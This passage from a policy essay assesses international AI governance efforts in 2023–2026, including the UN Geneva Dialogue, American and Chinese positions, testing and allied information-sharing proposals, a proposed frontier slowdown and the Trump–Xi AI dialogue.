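| Task | Result in Geneva |
|---|---|
| Turn principles into shared norms, with measurable indicators | Governments discussed compatible rules but adopted no norms or indicators |
| Confront the question of enforcement: voluntary, binding or a mixture | The co-chairs' main findings leave it open |
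| Bring in civil society, workers and human rights groups | More than 1,000 outside organizations took part, and each of the four themes had a non-government co-chair |
| Address risks the summit avoided, such as deepfakes, information warfare and environmental damage | The panel reported on the science, side events covered disinformation, and the Secretary-General pressed for an environmental transparency initiative |
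| Keep participation universal and avoid exclusionary blocs | Most of the world attended, but China founded a separate AI organization nine days later |

The Geneva Dialogue did best on participation and worst on norms and enforcement. It fell short partly because the UN did not set it up as a negotiating forum, so it could not have adopted the safety frameworks or benchmarks that Komaitis hoped would bind or guide national regulators. But on enforcement he asked only for a serious debate about whether such rules should be binding, and the Dialogue could have held one.

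The more concrete results came from Secretary-General António Guterres, who announced a child safety pledge and a network to help countries build AI skills. He also asked for a global fund for AI. If governments pay for it, the fund would do more than any declaration to address the complaint that poorer countries are included in the discussions but lack resources.

### The lowest common denominator

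Critics of large forums could have predicted a summary like this. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, argued that such a crowded meeting would not produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommended that experts and small groups of countries work out solutions before taking them to large gatherings. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij supports the UN process but says that including everyone, which gives the UN its legitimacy, also makes substantial agreement harder.

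The United Nations answers that it avoided negotiation on purpose, so that every country could take part on an equal footing and governments could build a shared understanding over several years. This explains the vagueness but doesn't fix it. De Mooij expects more from the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, whose co-chairs are supposed to work toward common understandings on priority issues.

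A stronger reply is that small forums haven't done much better. The G7 has few members, and its code isn't binding either. Governments' unwillingness to bind their companies seems to limit these texts more than the number of members does. Chatham House also leaves room for part of the UN's work, since it hopes the scientific panel will be one of the expert venues that can build trust between rival countries.

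Some useful agreements might be narrow enough for a universal forum. At a Security Council meeting on AI on September 23, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A shared definition of an incident would be modest, like the 65 American and European terms, but governments need one to compare incident reports.

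### American refusal and Chinese influence

The United States has opposed the UN's work on AI more firmly than any other major power. It spoke against all multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue's formal launch, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted no. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

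This is a serious problem for Komaitis. The UN science panel's preliminary report found that two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). A UN agreement that Washington ignored would not reach most of the companies that build frontier models. It could still help other countries decide how to buy and use AI, or how to protect children from it.

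American policy is less absolute than the speeches suggest. Washington refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025 but later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which describes its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding. Brookings reads this as a sign that the administration may accept cooperation without new obligations or institutions. If so, Washington is more likely to accept technical standards and voluntary reporting than any measure that Komaitis would say closes the enforcement gap.

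Komaitis warned of American isolation in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* in December 2025, after G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that tied AI to development. The United States took no part. By September 2026, all G20 members, including China, had backed American-led principles that favor using existing regulators and addressing demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Komaitis was right that the United States loses influence by staying away, but he underestimated how quickly it could recover that influence by taking part. The episode also shows that a broad forum can agree to call for less regulation.

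The other worry is China, and Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see its diplomacy at the UN as a threat to the United States. Several Council authors share the concern. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, published in August 2025, Kenton Thibaut wrote that China had spent years building coalitions of developing countries that vote its way in UN bodies. Komaitis himself wrote in the same piece that China uses the UN to bend international rules toward state control. In his March article, he doesn't explain how Geneva would prevent this. The Dialogue's open format helps somewhat, because companies and rights groups can challenge governments in the same room.

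Thibaut and the other contributors thought the United States was making China's task easier. Thibaut welcomed the Trump administration's plan to counter China in international bodies but doubted that a State Department losing experienced staff could carry it out. Trisha Ray pointed out that a country that sets the agenda can also keep subjects off it, and that Washington was undervaluing this power. Iria Puyosa added that developing countries would hesitate to depend on a supplier that seemed uninterested in their needs. These are competitive reasons for American participation, and a reader can accept them without sharing Komaitis's faith in the UN.

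Ray also compared China's proposal for a world AI organization in Shanghai to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. China and other emerging powers had long criticized ICANN as too American. She wrote that China might soon offer "an ICANN for AI" and that other countries might welcome it. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that eight more joined soon afterward and that Guterres attended the ceremony.

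Ray was right about the demand. The comparison with ICANN is weaker, since ICANN coordinates a system that every website needs and the Shanghai body so far controls nothing comparable. The Shanghai body is also outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although its founding agreement invokes the UN Charter. If the UN process declines, governments that want a forum on AI will have a Chinese one.

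For now, many of them are not committing to a single group. Caixin names Indonesia and Brazil among the founders. Indonesia had sent a minister to the Hiroshima meeting in Tokyo four months earlier, and Brazil had attended as an observer.

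## Frontier AI risk, and safety weighed against competitiveness

In November 2023, Council authors writing about the Bletchley summit doubted that frontier models were the most urgent problem in AI. By September 2026, the Council's president wanted the American and Chinese presidents to put the threat from those models first when they met. In between, other Council authors argued that safety would help countries compete. Their argument applies well to selling AI to banks and hospitals but less well to deciding how fast to build it.

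### Doubts about the frontier

Andrijanič and Lawler called the Bletchley Declaration a significant win for Britain, because the United States, the European Union and China had all signed it. But they questioned whether frontier risk was a priority for other countries, and whether it was the most pressing AI risk. They wanted later summits to cover the "full spectrum" of harms, including disinformation, biased algorithms and frontier risk.

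They had a point about other countries' priorities, because a government with no frontier company is more likely to come across a biased hiring program than a model that can help someone build a weapon. That doesn't settle which risk is more pressing. Officials can correct a biased program after people complain, but precautions against a model that helps someone make a pathogen are useful only if they are in place beforehand.

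Officials were moving from regulating the uses of AI to regulating the models themselves, and Lang thought they were taking the need for this for granted. Lang wanted them to agree on what a frontier model is and name the specific risks they had in mind before they regulated. Biden's executive order cited biological and cyber attacks.

The order relied partly on a computing threshold, which initially covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological data. Such thresholds are convenient because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Lang called computing power "not a particularly future-proof metric", and two trends support that view. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. Computing also gets cheaper,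 so the threshold will eventually cover models that everyone regards as ordinary.

### Testing as a means to adoption

At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron said it was time for "innovation and acceleration", and Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security risks. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes a wider retreat from safety over the following months. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, and Texas removed the high-risk provisions from its own. Forty-four European chief executives asked the EU to delay its AI Act. In June, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity, with a roadmap for adoption.

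Fuelle and Lang didn't ask governments to go back to the concerns of Bletchley. They accepted adoption as the goal and argued that "AI testing, evaluations, and governance are the methods" for reaching it. A company that can't tell whether a system will leak its data has a reason to put off buying, and a test result it trusts removes that reason. They gave governments four priorities:

1. Review existing rules for gaps opened by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement and can worsen old risks or create new ones. Any new rules should be flexible enough to fit later systems.
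2. Support industry-led discussions of open-source and open-weight models, whose components or trained parameters anyone can download. Companies need to know how open a model really is, what they must pass on to their own customers, and when using it could raise a national security problem.
3. Encourage internationally recognized tests and benchmarks. Evaluators report their results inconsistently, and trustworthy test data is scarce. Developers should also be able to improve a model after a test without tuning it so closely to familiar data that it fails on anything new.
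4. Bring governments and companies together across borders through the OECD, the UN and the network of national safety institutes, so that different approaches fit together and every company in the supply chain knows its responsibilities.

This is a good argument for testing whatever a buyer cares about. A bank will pay for evidence that a model handles its customers' accounts correctly. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the same model won't help a stranger attack a power grid, because the bank would bear only a small part of the damage. Buyers will therefore demand too little testing for catastrophic misuse, and governments will have to pay for the rest or require it. Fuelle and Lang ask governments mainly to encourage testing, which may be enough for the risks that buyers bear themselves but probably isn't enough for catastrophic misuse.

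### Sharing results among allies

Scott and Pan took the argument further in June 2026, in a chapter of the AI commission's report that calls American leadership on safety and security "a crucial ingredient" of AI leadership. If Washington doesn't provide it, they expect hostile states to export their own standards and technologies. They also see a commercial advantage in strong governance, because officials abroad want growth from AI and have to show citizens that they control the technology. AI agents make this harder, since their automated decisions can weaken human control and the security of the systems they run on.

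Part of Scott and Pan's plan built on existing rules. They wanted the United States to reach agreements with allies that went beyond privacy and covered high-risk uses, including national security uses that could undermine civil rights. They saw an opening in the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026, although a European proposal would delay them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already had an initiative on standards for AI agents, and they wanted Washington to take it to the International Organization for Standardization.

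The more ambitious part is a system for allies to exchange information about AI risks, vulnerabilities and capabilities in real time. The United States and Britain, which test advanced models regularly, would share their results with other countries. Members would meet common security requirements, such as encryption, audits and procedures for responding to incidents. Scott and Pan would start with the existing international network of testing institutes and add countries whose digital ministries do similar work. They would also use the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

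An ally that could read the test results wouldn't have to rely on an American company's assurance that a model is safe. Scott and Pan hope this would ease worries about digital sovereignty without strict rules requiring data to stay in the country. But a description of an unfixed flaw also shows how to exploit it. As more countries join, the warnings become more useful, but a leak also becomes more likely. The plan also leaves open whether companies would have to report incidents. Some results will embarrass American developers, several of which had executives on the commission. Allies will learn most about Washington's good faith from whether it shares those results.

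Allies had a new reason to worry about American control on June 12, eleven days after the chapter came out. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, an action that became known as the Fable 5 shutdown. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government's power to take a dangerous model off the market quickly is valuable for safety, but to an ally whose ministries depend on that model, it looks like the "kill switch" that Scott and Pan described. Washington could reduce this conflict by agreeing with allies in advance on the grounds for a shutdown and how much notice they would get.

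### The proposed slowdown

Neither Fuelle and Lang's plans nor Scott and Pan's would require a company to build less capable models or build them later. Others had begun to ask for such requirements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research until development could continue safely. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported in July on a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, giving governments more time to make policy and researchers more time to work on the risk of losing control of AI.

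In September the heads of two leading American companies took up the idea. Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which he considered a serious national security risk.

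The Council responded quickly, publishing *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) on September 14. In it, Council experts assessed the companies' commitments, the state of the technology and the risk to humanity. A week later the Council's GeoTech Center published *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), on how frontier AI was exposing the limits of testing and of US governance of emerging risks.

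The limits of testing are a problem for the Council's earlier argument. If countries rely on testing to adopt AI safely, unreliable tests leave a government with two choices when a new model arrives. It can wait for better tests, which is a slowdown even if it applies to one model at a time, or it can allow the model's release without knowing how dangerous it is.

A company's promise to wait is a form of self-regulation, and competition makes it fragile. The company that slows down loses customers and investment, while everyone shares the benefit. A rival that keeps going can gain on it, and the waiting company's managers then have to explain the delay to shareholders. Amodei's worry about China is the same problem between countries, and no American company can solve it alone.

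### Kempe's two views of the race

Ten months before his September 14 column, Kempe called AI "the most consequential tech race since the dawn of the nuclear age" in the Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (November 2025). He warned that if the United States lost, AI could become "more of an instrument for political and autocratic control", and that the winner's values would shape norms on everything from digital commerce to autonomous warfare. He mentioned catastrophic harm in passing, when he compared AI with the Manhattan Project, and he proposed no talks with China.

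By September 2026, Kempe saw the technology itself as the danger and thought reducing it required Xi's help. He hadn't given up on competition. In his headline, he asked the two presidents to "rethink how to run the AI race", not to call it off, and a country can try to win a race while wanting rules for it. But the earlier column treated China only as a rival, and a reader who accepted its account of the stakes would need persuading that Washington should devote a summit to shared risks.

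The earlier column also raises a practical difficulty for the later one. Kempe observed that private companies, not governments, had produced the recent advances, and that Washington couldn't direct its companies the way Beijing directs Chinese ones. Xi might therefore find it easier than Trump to carry out a promise about frontier AI. But the close ties between the Chinese state and industry could also make it harder for outsiders to check whether China was keeping that promise.

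### What Trump and Xi agreed

Later the same day, the Atlantic Council published a companion article, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose headline continued, "Don't count them out either." It said worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. Most outside analysts also expected something modest. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about.

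In May, before an earlier Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, Singer (2026) had made the best case for narrow talks in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer explained that the 2024 talks in Geneva failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Chinese researchers had since begun to study the same risks. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. This weakens, at least on testing, Jain and Kroenig's objection that the two governments are too far apart for useful talks.

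Singer wanted the governments to begin with methods of testing models for extreme risks, for example by comparing how they organize red teams. He ruled out a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would loosen its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety measures. He also thought a broad détente in AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable.

The September summit in Washington followed this pattern fairly closely. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days earlier, in talks that left out chip export controls. The two presidents then agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to a channel for communicating about incidents, but not to a slowdown. Berkowitz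 (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in terms is harmless in a press release, but it would matter in defining an incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake, officials would need to know at once whether they had to report it.

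*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting later in November, Bessent said competition wouldn't affect the understanding on military AI. Lawder and Chiacu reported that he also called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That same week, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.

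Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Frontier AI risk got onto their agenda as Kempe had asked, though perhaps not because he asked. Neither leader has yet accepted a limit on frontier development. America's allies are not part of the dialogue, so a Chinese warning would help Britain or South Korea only if Washington passed it on. The network Scott and Pan propose could carry such warnings if governments built it.

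### When safety costs a lead

Council authors have good reason to say that safety can help American companies sell. Shared standards spare developers repeat tests, and a government that helps write a standard gives its own companies a head start in meeting it. But the argument assumes that a country gains by being safer than its competitors. It gives no reason to make a competitor's products safer, and exchanging testing methods with China would do that. If good testing wins customers, as Fuelle and Lang argue, better tests will also help Chinese companies win them.

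The exchange is probably still worth making. A Chinese model that helps someone release a pathogen would endanger Americans too, and Singer expects Chinese models to match the cyber capabilities of leading American ones soon. He thinks the governments shouldn't reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that a model could use to do harm. He wants American developers to help set these limits, and officials to keep the companies' own interests in mind. Under these rules, a general method for organizing a red team is fairly safe to share, but a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is not.

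A slowdown is much harder to reconcile with competitiveness. The best argument against one is that a developer that is ahead can delay a release to fix a problem and still have the best model, whereas one that is behind will feel pressure to skip tests. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the dangerous models would still arrive, and Washington would have less influence over how anyone built or used them. This is the strongest version of Bessent's claim that the American lead is a defense, and Amodei also worries about Chinese companies pulling ahead. The argument also implies that the United States should be willing to use some of its lead for testing, since the lead doesn't make anyone safer if none of it is used for safety.

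The best argument for a slowdown is that a country that loses ground in AI can try to catch up, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. In a close race, each government's fear of the other gives it a reason to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the obstacle to safety. An agreement that bound both would let each slow down without giving the other the lead, which neither can do alone.

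How much a slowdown would hurt American competitiveness also depends on what China is trying to do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of a race may misrepresent Chinese priorities, and that it undermines cooperation when governments need it most. Kempe's own 2025 column offers some support for the first claim, since Tess deBlanc-Knowles told him that China stood out for using AI across its economy. If that is China's main aim, American companies could delay their most advanced models for a while without losing the contest Beijing cares about most. They would still risk letting China use the delay to catch up at the frontier.

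Without an agreement, the United States can slow down only by about as much as it is ahead. A longer pause requires China to pause too, and some way to check that it has. This is why Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposal. Inspectors could more easily look for large clusters of chips than judge what a model can do, so the most practical limit is on the computing used in training. Such a limit has the weakness Lang identified in 2023. As developers learn to do more with less computing, the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on a new number each time.
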